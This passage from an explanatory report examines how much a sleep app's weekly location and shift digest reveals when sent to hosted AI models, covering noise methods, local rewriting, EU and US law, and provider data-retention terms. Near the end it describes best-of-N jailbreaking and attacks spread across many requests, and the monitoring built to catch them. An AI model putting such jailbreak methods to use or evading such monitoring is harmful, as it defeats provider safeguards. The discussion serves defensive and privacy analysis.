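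The digest's rounding moves a home by about 350 metres on average at 50 degrees of latitude, slightly more than the noise does. But the noise has another advantage, which is that it has no grid lines. Rounding always puts two neighbours on opposite sides of a grid line in different squares, so the provider can tell them apart with certainty, whereas their reports would look much the same with the noise.

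### Reporting home every night

Rounding has one advantage over adding fresh noise to each report. The nurse's home falls in the same square every time, so a hundred rounded reports reveal no more than one, whereas averaging a hundred noisy reports cancels out most of the error.

With ε = ln 4 / 200 m, the typical error in each coordinate (its standard deviation) is √3/ε, or 250 metres. If the app reports the nurse's home on 30 nights with fresh noise each night, an attacker can average the reports. This reduces the typical error by a factor of √30, to 46 metres, which may be close enough to pick out a building.

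The formal guarantee also weakens with each report. Andrés and colleagues show that n separate reports, each satisfying the condition with ε, together satisfy it only with nε. For two homes 200 metres apart, the factor of four becomes 16 after two reports and about a billion billion after 30. This factor is an upper limit on what the reports could reveal, but a limit that large gives no useful protection.

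The phone could instead draw the noise for her home once, store the result and send it every time. Sending it repeatedly would then reveal nothing more about where she lives. But a random point with six decimal places is as distinctive as a user number, and the provider could use it to link her data from different weeks. The app should therefore round the noisy point before sending it, which doesn't weaken the guarantee. She also has four other places, and if each has its own noise, the five reports together satisfy the condition only with 5ε.

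Noise can't hide what an attacker can deduce from other facts. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that a user is at an airport but not which one. A reported location that reveals only the city is enough to identify the airport. Likewise, if the nurse's hours suggest hospital work and the nearest other hospital is five kilometres away, moving her reported location by 289 metres doesn't hide which hospital she works at.

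Mishra and colleagues tested how well noise would have protected the Japanese data. They first applied geo-indistinguishability with a radius of one kilometre, which they consider fairly strong. Nagoya remained the best match. Guesses about people's homes became only somewhat less accurate, and the researchers warn that repeated visits to the same places can still reveal them.

They also tried randomised response, which reports the true cell with probability

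e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

where N is the number of cells, and otherwise picks another cell at random. When ε was 2 or less, it became much harder to recover people's home and work cells, but the data also gave a badly distorted picture of where the population was. At 6 or more, that picture was fairly accurate again, but an attacker could recover homes and workplaces nearly as well as before.

With 40,000 cells and an ε of 6, only about 1% of the reports are true, but repeated reports can still reveal where someone lives. If the dataset records someone at home for eight half-hours a night over 75 nights, about six of those 600 reports would give the right cell. The other 594 would be scattered so widely that three would rarely land in the same cell.

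Finally, they shuffled the cells separately for each user, which destroyed the geography and left the data almost useless for analysis. Nagoya was still the best match, though far less clearly. None of the three methods both protected the users and kept the data useful. The tests used a published dataset with weeks of location points per person, which is harder to protect than a single digest, but ten linked digests would be much closer to that dataset.

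### Advice for one person and totals for many

Differential privacy works well for statistics. Suppose the developer wants the average time the app's 20,000 users slept last night, and limits each person's figure to between 0 and 12 hours. One person can change the average by at most 12 hours divided by 20,000, or about two seconds. With ε set to ln 4, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1.6 seconds, too little to notice.

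Now suppose the app sends a hosted model only the nurse's own sleep, under the same limit. Her data can change this figure by the full 12 hours, so the noise averages 8.7 hours in size. Five hours of sleep could easily become 13, or minus 3. Raising ε to 24 would reduce the average error to half an hour, but the limit would then be a factor of more than 20 billion.

Better noise would not solve this problem. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, but advice about the nurse's tiredness has to depend on her data to be useful.

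The developer could calculate the totals without users having to trust it. If every phone added 8.7 hours of noise to its figure before sending it, the individual figures would be worthless, but the average of all 20,000 would typically be off by about five minutes. The developer could then send every phone the usual sleep time for night workers, and the nurse's phone could compare it with her own sleep time without sending hers anywhere.

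Adding noise to one person's data can work when the phone can correct for it. In Andrés and colleagues' Paris example, someone wants restaurants within 300 metres. The phone sends a noisy location, asks for everything within about a kilometre of it, and discards the restaurants that are too far from the user's real position. This succeeds 95% of the time. An app could use the same method to find the nurse a gym, but not to correct advice that a model has based on the wrong hours of sleep.

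### Would noise on the text work?

A newer method adds noise to the prompt itself. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, replace characters at random and ask the hosted model to repair the text before answering. The phone keeps each character with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 93)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 printable characters. A model can usually recognise a damaged common word from its length and the words around it. A rare surname is much harder to restore, because many names would fit.

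With ε at 5.5 per character, about 72% of characters stay unchanged. In tests on medical notes, GPT-4o mini restored 70% of ordinary words but only 18% of sensitive ones, such as names and record numbers. Summaries of the repaired notes were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The method doesn't require the app to detect identifiers, so it also protects those that a stripping tool would miss.

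Here ε applies to one character, so the formal limit for a six-letter name is six times as high, at 33. Most of the protection comes from rare names being hard to guess. A developer also cannot compare ε values between methods. With ε at 4, this method changes about 63% of characters, while the word-swapping method that Agyemang and colleagues tested changes about 1.8% of eligible words.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues didn't test coordinates or times, but the results would probably be poor. A time such as "20:00" has five characters and would have only about a 20% chance of arriving intact. The model could guess the colon, but the rest of the sentence rarely shows whether a shift began at 20:00 or 21:00. The digest would often lose the details that explain the nurse's sleep.

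Her anchor places would be easier to recover. If the digest repeats her home coordinates for each of seven nights, the noise damages each copy differently. For each position, there is a more than 99% chance that the right character appears in at least two copies, while the wrong ones would seldom agree. Taking the most common character in each position would therefore reconstruct her home, much as averaging does when the noise shifts locations on the map. Her other places are in the same city, so their coordinates also repeat the leading digits. The method would damage the one-off events that the model needs while leaving the places that identify her recoverable.

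The researchers acknowledge that the protection is weaker when pieces of data are related, and that someone with a list of candidates, such as a staff directory, could try each one and check whether it fits. They treat guessing from a list as a different kind of attack, but it is the one the payroll office would use.

### Sending less

Instead of disguising the record, the app could leave most of it on the phone. It could calculate how long the nurse slept after each shift and send only a conclusion, such as "two short sleeps after late shifts". The provider could not then recover the five squares by averaging reports or aligning maps, because it would never have received them.

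Summarising has no equivalent of ε to limit what the conclusion reveals, and a conclusion can be more sensitive than the figures behind it. "Possible sleep disorder" discloses more about someone's health than a list of bedtimes. The app can also summarise only what its designers thought to measure. If the nurse's sleep got worse after a clinic visit because of a new medicine, a summary of shifts and sleep would leave out both the visit and the medicine.

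Her question may also mention the new stroke unit, so a small model on her own device could rewrite it. In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which a local model writes a new question without the private details, a hosted model answers it, and the local model combines the answer with the original question. In one example, the local model turned a message about a named customer's clothes into a request to paraphrase a message about "a customer's attire".

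The experiment used 237 real questions people had asked ChatGPT, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o mini as the hosted one. A model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one the person had originally received.

| Method | Answers at least as good | Private items sent |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, full question | 88.2% | 100% |
| Hosted model, private items deleted | 77.2% | 0% |
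| Local rewriting, then hosted model | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | None |

Rewriting did better than deletion. But the local model alone, which sent nothing, scored within four percentage points of the full system, or about nine questions out of 237. The judge agreed with human raters only about two thirds of the time, so a gap this small may not be real. For questions like these, answering on the device could be the better choice.

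But the result depends on the device. The researchers ran their local models on a data-centre processor. With a one-billion-parameter model, which a phone could run more easily, only 58% of the answers were good enough and 39% of the private items leaked. These models date from 2024, and newer small ones may do better. Li and colleagues also counted only explicit items such as names and employers, and tested single questions rather than conversations. The local model sometimes changed the request altogether, in one case replacing a request to rewrite an email with a question about cheap transport.

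### Which details does the answer need?

A local model has to select which details to leave out. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested which details matter by removing one sensitive statement at a time from 384 prompts, each containing five, and scoring the new answers with a model trained to rate quality. Their categories included health and behaviour, with behaviour covering daily routines and travel patterns.

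Removing health details lowered the score by 5.78 points when users wanted personal support, but raised it slightly when they wanted analysis or a task done. The nurse is asking partly for support and partly for help solving a problem, so we can't tell from these results whether her prompt should include the clinic visit.

Replacing a detail with an invented one can be worse than deleting it. For health details in tasks, deletion scored 14 points higher than replacement, because the model treated the invented fact as true. If an app changed a nurse's night shifts to day shifts, the model might advise her to go to bed at ten in the evening. In personal support, replacement scored slightly higher than deletion, because it gave the model something to respond to.

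Deleting one detail may also hide nothing, because a model can infer it from others. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that a model told someone is a student can infer that they study. Deleting the word "hospital" from the nurse's digest likewise achieves little if her question still mentions a ward and 12-hour nights.

They then trained a small local model, Veilmind-4B, to keep, delete or replace each statement and to put the real details back into the reply. They compared its two settings with PAPILLON on 200 prompts, using a different model as the judge.

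| Method | Answers at least as good | Sensitive statements still sent |
|---|---|---|
| Veilmind, usefulness first | 87.0% | 72.8% |
| Veilmind, privacy first | 66.0% | 40.5% |
| PAPILLON | 24.0% | 32.3% |

Even the private setting left two in five sensitive statements in the prompt, and a third of the answers got worse. These prompts contained many personal circumstances as well as names, so they resemble the digest more than Li and colleagues' questions do. The comparison calls for caution, though, because PAPILLON scored only 25% when Liu and colleagues ran it on its own benchmark, where Li and colleagues had reported 85.5%. The change of judge may explain part of this gap, which suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on either score without testing the app's own questions.

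One of their examples shows that a judge can miss how withholding details limits the hosted model's answer. A user asked for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. The local model sent a question about travelling from "a city in the Balkans" to "a city in Italy", and the hosted model suggested a ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The local model then put the two cities back and added the missing roads. The judge gave the example full marks for both privacy and usefulness, although the hosted model was never given the starting city and so could not compare routes from Belgrade.

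### Four versions of the digest

The nurse's digest can shrink in the same way, from the full record to one sentence.

| What the app sends | What it still reveals | Advice it still supports |
|---|---|---|
| The full record: five squares with categories and hours, sleep times, app totals, user number | Her home area and workplace, her routine, visits to a clinic and a place of worship, a link to other weeks | Detailed advice on sleep, travel between places, exercise and phone use |
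| A timetable: "Tuesday, work 20:00 to 08:00, sleep 10:00 to 15:00", and so on for seven days, with no other places | Which nights she worked and when she slept | Detailed advice on when to sleep, including changes between day and night |
| Totals: "Three 12-hour night shifts; about 5 hours' sleep after two of them and 7 after the third; 8 hours on other nights" | Night work, the length of her shifts, short sleep | Advice on recovering after night shifts, but not on their order |
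| One sentence: "Two short sleeps after late shifts. What could help?" | That somebody works late and slept badly twice | General advice on light, caffeine, naps and a dark bedroom |

The first cut brings the largest gain. The timetable contains no coordinates, so an outsider would not know which city to search, yet it keeps nearly everything a model needs to explain the nurse's tiredness. It protects her less from her employer. Suppose 350 people at the hospital worked three nights that week, spread evenly over the 35 possible combinations of nights. The payroll office would find ten people who fit the timetable. With the full record, it could also use her home square and would probably identify her.

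The totals would fit all 350, because the hospital doesn't know how long its staff sleep. The single sentence would fit anyone in any city who works late.

These numbers apply to a single week. If the user number stayed the same, the provider could link the weekly totals, just as it can link full digests. If each week were equally likely to have two, three or four night shifts, regardless of the week before, there would be 59,049 possible sequences over ten weeks, and the nurse would probably be the only one of the 350 with hers.

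When the nurse asks why she is tired, sending only the totals seems the best way to start. If more detail is needed, the app can ask whether her shifts ran on consecutive nights or whether she has started a new medicine, and she can decide whether to answer. The app could also request advice on a dozen common shift patterns at once, then show her only the part that applies. That would reveal almost nothing about her week, but the reply would be longer and less personal.

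The provider can see when even the one-sentence version arrives, and those times can show when the nurse wakes up. Agyemang and colleagues state that their tools don't hide the timing or number of requests, or which model the user chose. The phone could delay each request by a random few hours, but then the nurse would have to wait for her answer.

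## When does the law still treat stripped metadata as personal data?

The digest may still be personal data in law, however much the developer shortens it. If it is, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require the developer to have a legal basis for using it, to tell the nurse which parties receive it, and to honour her rights, such as access and erasure. These duties do not apply to anonymous data. American rules are more scattered, and several depend on how precisely a record locates a person.

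### Identifiable to whom?

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can make someone identifiable. The digest plainly relates to the nurse, because it describes what she did, but it is less clear whether she is identifiable from it.

Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling them out. This applies whether the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, or "another person" would use those means. How likely they are to be used depends on objective factors, including cost, time and the available technology. Pseudonymised data count as information about an identifiable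 person if someone could use additional information to attribute the data to that person.

The developer can look up the nurse's user number in its list of accounts, but the provider can't. On a strict reading of the recital, the digest is personal data for everyone who holds it, because someone can use the list to identify her. On a relative reading, it is personal data only for holders who can identify her.

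### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice of the EU accepted the relative reading, with conditions, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to Deloitte, an auditing and advisory company. Each comment had a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could link to a person. The SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and after five complaints the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB.

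The judges rejected the EDPS's argument that coded comments are always personal data, for everyone, as long as information that could identify the commenters exists somewhere. They reasoned that this would leave the recital's factors of cost, time and technology with no practical effect. They added that the law can't impose duties such as informing people on an organisation that has no way of finding out who those people are.

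The same record can therefore be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient, provided two conditions set by the Court of Justice of the EU are met. The recipient must be unable to undo the coding while the data are under its control, and the coding must actually prevent the recipient from identifying the person by other means, including cross-checking with other information. The digest is much more likely than a comment about a bank to fail the second condition, because a week of places and shifts gives the recipient far more to cross-check.

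The EDPS also feared that organisations could freely share or publish coded data once the data fell outside the law. The Court answered that each transfer requires a new assessment. If a later recipient might reasonably be able to identify the person, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient does with them. So a provider that couldn't identify the nurse would still be disclosing personal data if it passed her digest to her hospital.

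The SRB lost on its duty to inform. When a controller collects data, it has to name the recipients, or at least the categories of recipient, so that people can decide whether to provide the data. The comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

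The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and the Court interprets the two alike. The nurse's app must therefore tell her, when it collects her data, that a model provider will receive them, even if the provider will see only a number.

### An attempt to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, it would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. In substance, they provide that:

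1. Information is not personal data for everyone merely because somebody can identify the person.
2. It is not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
3. It does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The first two are close to the ruling. The third is harder to reconcile with it, because the Court had held that when a sender gives data to somebody who can identify the person, the data can indirectly become personal for the sender too.

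Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states also resisted it, and a February 2026 draft removed it. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called it a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Supporters of reform also worried that, unless the regulators themselves were changed, they would interpret any new exemption as narrowly as the old rules (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

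The governments then looked for a compromise that left the definition unchanged. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a draft of 3 September 2026 provided that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which it had not reached by then. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb. Until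 the institutions agree, the current definition and the Court's reading of it apply.

The EDPB was still working on its 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation already take the ruling into account.

### The digest in the developer's hands

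The digest is personal data for the developer because the developer holds the list of accounts. Some of it may also fall into the GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion, because it shows visits to a clinic and a place of worship. The developer may use such data only if one of a few exceptions applies, such as the nurse's explicit consent.

Stripping or blurring the digest doesn't exempt the developer from these rules, because anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data and needs a legal basis. Under the EDPB draft, companies also shouldn't describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. An app that removed her email address and told her the digest was anonymous would be misinforming her.

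### The digest in the provider's hands

Whether the digest is personal data for the provider depends first on whose purposes the provider serves. If it only answers requests on the developer's behalf, it is a processor, and the EDPB would judge the data from the developer's perspective. The digest would then be personal data for the provider even if nobody there could identify the nurse. The regulators infer this from the purpose of the GDPR, since a company could otherwise avoid its duties by outsourcing the work. In one of their examples, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both because the retailer knows who the customers are.

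This greatly limits what the developer gains from the SRB ruling. The GDPR still covers even a well-disguised digest while the provider is working on the developer's instructions.

A provider that uses the digest for its own purposes, such as training a new model, is in a different position. The EDPB compares it with an independent research institute that receives patient records from a hospital and decides how to use them. Such an institute is judged by its own ability to identify the patients.

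On that test, the fixed user number counts heavily against the provider, because being able to block one user's number is enough to identify someone in the EDPB's sense. A provider might reply that the SRB case was about attributing comments to their authors, whereas a blocked number can't be traced to a person. But Recital 26 itself mentions singling out, which supports the regulators' view.

The provider could also say that it has no interest in the nurse's identity. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motive, which is hard to prove and may change, and notes that organisations sometimes identify people by accident. A ban on re-identification in the developer's contract would help a little. The regulators count a legal prohibition as a real obstacle unless evidence shows that people ignore it, but they treat a contract only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties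 can change or ignore it.

The table shows how these principles apply to four versions of the record when the request passes through the developer's server and the provider is pursuing its own purposes.

| What the provider receives | For the developer | For the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Full digest, fixed user number | Personal data | Very probably personal data |
| Full digest, new number each time | Personal data | Probably personal data, since the places and hours remain |
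| Totals for one week, new number each time | Personal data while it can match them to an account | Possibly anonymous |
| "Two short sleeps after late shifts", no number | Personal data while it can match them to an account | Probably anonymous |

If the phone connects directly to the provider, the provider also receives the phone's IP address. In an earlier case, Breyer, the Court held that data about an unnamed website visitor were personal for the site's operator because it had legal means of getting the information needed to identify the visitor from someone else. Under that ruling, the law might still apply to a provider even if only the nurse's phone company knows whose address it is.

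### Does cheap re-identification change the answer?

The Court treats a means of identification as unlikely to be used if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Thees and colleagues argue that much supposedly anonymous data was safe only because identifying people took too much work. An attempt with an agent now costs a few dollars, and they argue that this strengthens the case that re-identification is reasonably likely under Recital 26.

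The EDPB broadly agrees. It notes in its draft that most known techniques already run on ordinary computers, so the main expense is often finding the additional information. It expects agents to reduce that expense too, at least when the information is public.

Two further points in the draft make the Swiss results more important than their 42% success rate suggests. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so the system's failure to name some people doesn't make the dataset anonymous. A technique also counts only if an attacker can rely on its answers. The EDPB's example of one that doesn't count is somebody who infers the salaries of a whole workforce but gets only one right with any confidence, and can't tell whose. The Swiss system would count because nearly all the names it returned were correct. A company would therefore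 struggle to call a collection of precise traces anonymous.

The case for treating the digest as personal data is weaker, because the Swiss system started from exact coordinates. Cheap agents therefore don't prove that a provider could identify the nurse from public sources. But the law takes foreseeable technology into account, and the EDPB says that anonymous data become personal again if identification is likely enough. A provider that keeps digests for years should expect to repeat the assessment.

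### Does a kilometre escape American law?

Privacy laws in many US states treat precise location as sensitive data and define "precise" by distance. California's law covers data used to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). Virginia and many other states use 1,750 feet (533 metres).

California counts a location as precise if it places someone within an area of almost exactly one square kilometre or less. Rounding coordinates to 0.01 degree gives a square that gets smaller towards the north, so the same rounding can fall on either side of that limit. The square covers 1.02 square kilometres in Los Angeles, which is just too large to count as precise, and 0.98 in San Francisco, which is small enough to count. The dividing line is at about 36 degrees north. A developer who rounds to 0.01 degree would therefore comply by accident in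 Los Angeles but not in San Francisco.

Virginia's wording refers to location "within a radius of 1,750 feet". At that state's latitude, about 84% of a square lies within that distance of its centre, with only the corners outside. It is unclear whether the square is precise enough to meet Virginia's wording, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the corners to argue that it isn't.

Place categories weaken the argument further, since a label such as "clinic" can point to a single building, whatever the coordinates show.

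A business in Virginia needs consent to use a person's precise location, and a Californian can tell a business to limit its use of theirs. A location less precise than the legal radius loses this extra protection, but it is still personal data if the business can reasonably link it to someone, as the app's developer can. Data that reveal religious belief are sensitive in both states, however vague the location is.

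Both states exempt de-identified data, meaning data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, if the business also publicly promises not to re-identify it and contractually binds recipients to do the same. Contracts are therefore part of the American definition, a role the EDPB would not give them. But the data must still not be reasonably linkable to a person, which would be hard to achieve with the full digest.

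### What the Federal Trade Commission did about location brokers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought cases against two sellers of location data in December 2024 and finalized the settlements in January 2025. It alleged that Gravy Analytics sold location data without verifying that people had consented, and sold inferences about their health and religion drawn from the places they visited. It alleged that Mobilewalla collected phone locations from automated auctions for advertising space, including auctions it did not win.

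The brokers' records carried an advertising identifier, a random string assigned to a phone, instead of a name. The FTC did not accept that this made the records anonymous, because a phone's movements can reveal where its owner lives. The settlements restrict what the companies may do with data about sensitive places, including medical facilities and religious organisations. Two of the five places in the nurse's digest fall into these categories.

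These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and an app that sends a digest to answer its user's question is not selling her location data. The commissioners also disagreed about how far the law reaches. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, supported the charge over selling precise location data without consent but objected to the charge over sorting people into sensitive categories. The cases are therefore a better guide to the risk of selling a digest than to the risk of sending one to a model.

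FTC staff wrote in July 2024 that hashing doesn't make data anonymous, because companies can still use an unchanging hash to track a person. In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that the therapy service BetterHelp had uploaded its customers' hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them to its own users. A developer who sends the nurse's hashed email address as her user code and tells her she is anonymous could face a charge of deception.

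### When the provider is in a country of concern

A US Justice Department rule goes further than any of these. It restricts Americans from giving certain countries, including China and Russia, access to large amounts of sensitive data, even if the data are anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted. The department is concerned about national security, because a foreign government may be able to re-identify people by combining a dataset with others it holds. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, with some compliance duties following that October.

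The rule defines precise location as anything accurate to within 1,000 metres. The farthest corner of the digest's square is about 700 metres from its centre, so the rounded location still counts as precise. Location data count as bulk once they cover more than 1,000 American devices over 12 months, a threshold that a moderately popular sleep app could easily pass. Health data, which include logs of exercise habits, have a separate threshold of more than 10,000 people.

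If such an app sent its American users' digests to a model run by a company in China, paying for that service would probably be a vendor agreement, which the rule permits only if the developer meets federal security requirements. These requirements aim to stop the foreign company from seeing data it could link to people, but an ordinary hosted model has to read the digest. If the arrangement amounted to selling or licensing the data, the rule would prohibit it outright.

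The rule concerns who gets access to the data, not where the model was developed. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines in the United States. If nobody covered by the rule has access to those machines, sending the digests there would not trigger the rule.

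## What do providers promise about the data, and what can override the promise?

The contract between the provider and the app's developer sets how many days the provider may keep the nurse's digest and which of its employees may open it. Privacy law rarely specifies either. The nurse isn't a party to that contract, and "the customer" in a provider's promises means the developer.

Most of these promises cover customer content, meaning prompts and responses. Providers hold system data under separate terms. OpenAI defines system data as account data, metadata and usage data that don't contain customer content. Its examples include billing records, usage statistics and support requests. The nurse's places and hours are metadata about her life, but they count as customer content because the app writes them into the prompt.

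### OpenAI's terms for developers

OpenAI doesn't train its models on what developers send through its API unless they opt in. But by default, it keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. If the app sends one digest a week, the logs hold four or five of the nurse's digests at any time, all under the same user number. Under the earlier assumptions about her ward, only two or three of her 40 colleagues would match four digests.

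Some features need to keep another copy of the data to work, and OpenAI calls this copy application state. A developer can ask OpenAI to approve one of two stricter settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse logs and leaves every feature available. Zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request, also keeps customer content out of those logs, and it stops OpenAI's two main request services from saving responses even if the developer's code turns saving on. Neither setting removes the storage that other features depend on.

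| How the app uses the API | What OpenAI stores by default | What zero data retention changes |
|---|---|---|
| One question through the Chat Completions service | A log entry, for up to 30 days | OpenAI keeps no log entry |
| One question through the newer Responses service | A log entry, and the response for at least 30 days | OpenAI keeps neither |
| A running conversation stored on OpenAI's servers | The conversation, until the developer deletes it | The conversation stays |
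| A file of past digests for the model to consult | A log entry, and the file until the developer deletes it | The file stays |
| Thousands of users' digests submitted as one overnight batch | A log entry, and the batch until the developer deletes it | The batch stays |

A developer with approval for zero data retention could therefore lose much of that protection by storing data about the nurse's past weeks in a conversation on OpenAI's servers. Even for an ordinary question, OpenAI may store the model's intermediate calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, to avoid repeating them when the next prompt begins with the same text.

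OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review, whatever the setting. This wouldn't affect a digest sent as text. Outside tools are a more likely gap in protection because they follow their own retention terms. OpenAI also excludes live web search from the agreements it signs to handle American health records. A hospital that offered the nurse's app under such an agreement would have to limit searches to stored pages.

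Developers can also choose where OpenAI stores customer content, an option called data residency. In Australia, Canada, Japan and several other regions, the choice covers only storage, and OpenAI may process the prompt elsewhere. System data can leave any chosen region. OpenAI counts the structure a developer specifies for the model's replies as system data, so a developer who named a field "visits to the oncology clinic" would put a health detail outside the residency promise.

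OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice in advance. It can replace it in one of two ways:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own systems, and its staff don't review them unless the law requires it.
- Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep the content that its automated checks flag, and its staff may read it.

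The contract itself therefore allows exceptions, even without a court order or data theft. A developer who told the nurse that "the AI company keeps nothing" might later have to correct that statement.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

A provider that doesn't store requests can still check each one as it arrives. That worked reasonably well when people mostly asked single questions, but models now carry out tasks that run for hours, and some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests.

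Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that OpenAI executive Aleah Houze gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from a student or a security engineer, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

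A check that examines one request at a time also misses repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. Stolen passwords and keys are similarly hard to detect because the thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with the real customer's behaviour.

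These arguments are sound, but acting on them conflicts with the nurse's interests. To find such a pattern, the provider has to store requests for weeks and link related ones, which also makes her easier to identify.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic acted first, requiring 30 days' retention from 9 June 2026 for its most capable models, at the time Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offered them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the change affected only organisations with zero data retention, because the company already kept everyone else's conversations. Developers who used the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud also had to turn retention on, but the data stayed with the cloud company.

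In the first version of the policy, Anthropic let employees open a stored conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do this. Their software prevented copying and downloading, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

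Anthropic soon loosened the wording. By late July, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave a flag for "potential harm" as one example of what could lead to human review. It had dropped the word "serious" and no longer mentioned the block on copying. An automated flag had also become enough to keep a conversation beyond 30 days, which can mean up to two years under Anthropic's general policy. The practice may have changed less than the text, but developers can hold the company only to what the text says.

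Many businesses objected. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who said companies had an "almost allergic reaction". He spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the decision would be unpopular and might lose it business if competitors didn't follow, but called the decision essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

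The rule never applied to Anthropic's other models, for which eligible customers can still have zero data retention. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks. A result might record that a request raised no concern, without including the places or times mentioned in the request.

### OpenAI's alternative

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It is meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. For a developer with zero data retention, it works roughly like this:

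1. The app sends a request, and the model reads it and replies.
2. A copy of the prompt and the reply goes into storage that the developer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests from that storage together.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The developer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example by restricting access. The developer can investigate in its own records, and may choose to show OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal.

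OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the developer controls. Its current terms describe the logs under Private Retention as encrypted and closed to human review "unless required by applicable law", but don't specify who holds the key. Someone can probably decrypt the logs, since an exception for legally required review would make little sense otherwise.

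The third step is also hard to reconcile with a locked store, because software has to be able to read text to look for patterns in it. OpenAI intends protected hardware to keep its staff out while the software reads the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details weren't public. OpenAI had promised a white paper for September, and its terms now refer developers to one.

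The arrangement may expose the most user data when someone appeals. Suppose the nurse asked one week which sleeping pills were dangerous in large doses, and mentioned the next week that she worked alone at night with sedated patients. An automated system might raise an alert. OpenAI would know only the alert's category and severity, so the easiest way for the developer to clear her would be to send OpenAI her messages. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such designs.

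### Anthropic lets customers hold the log

Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September, the day it released Claude Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are each optional, so a customer who adopts only one gets only part of the protection.

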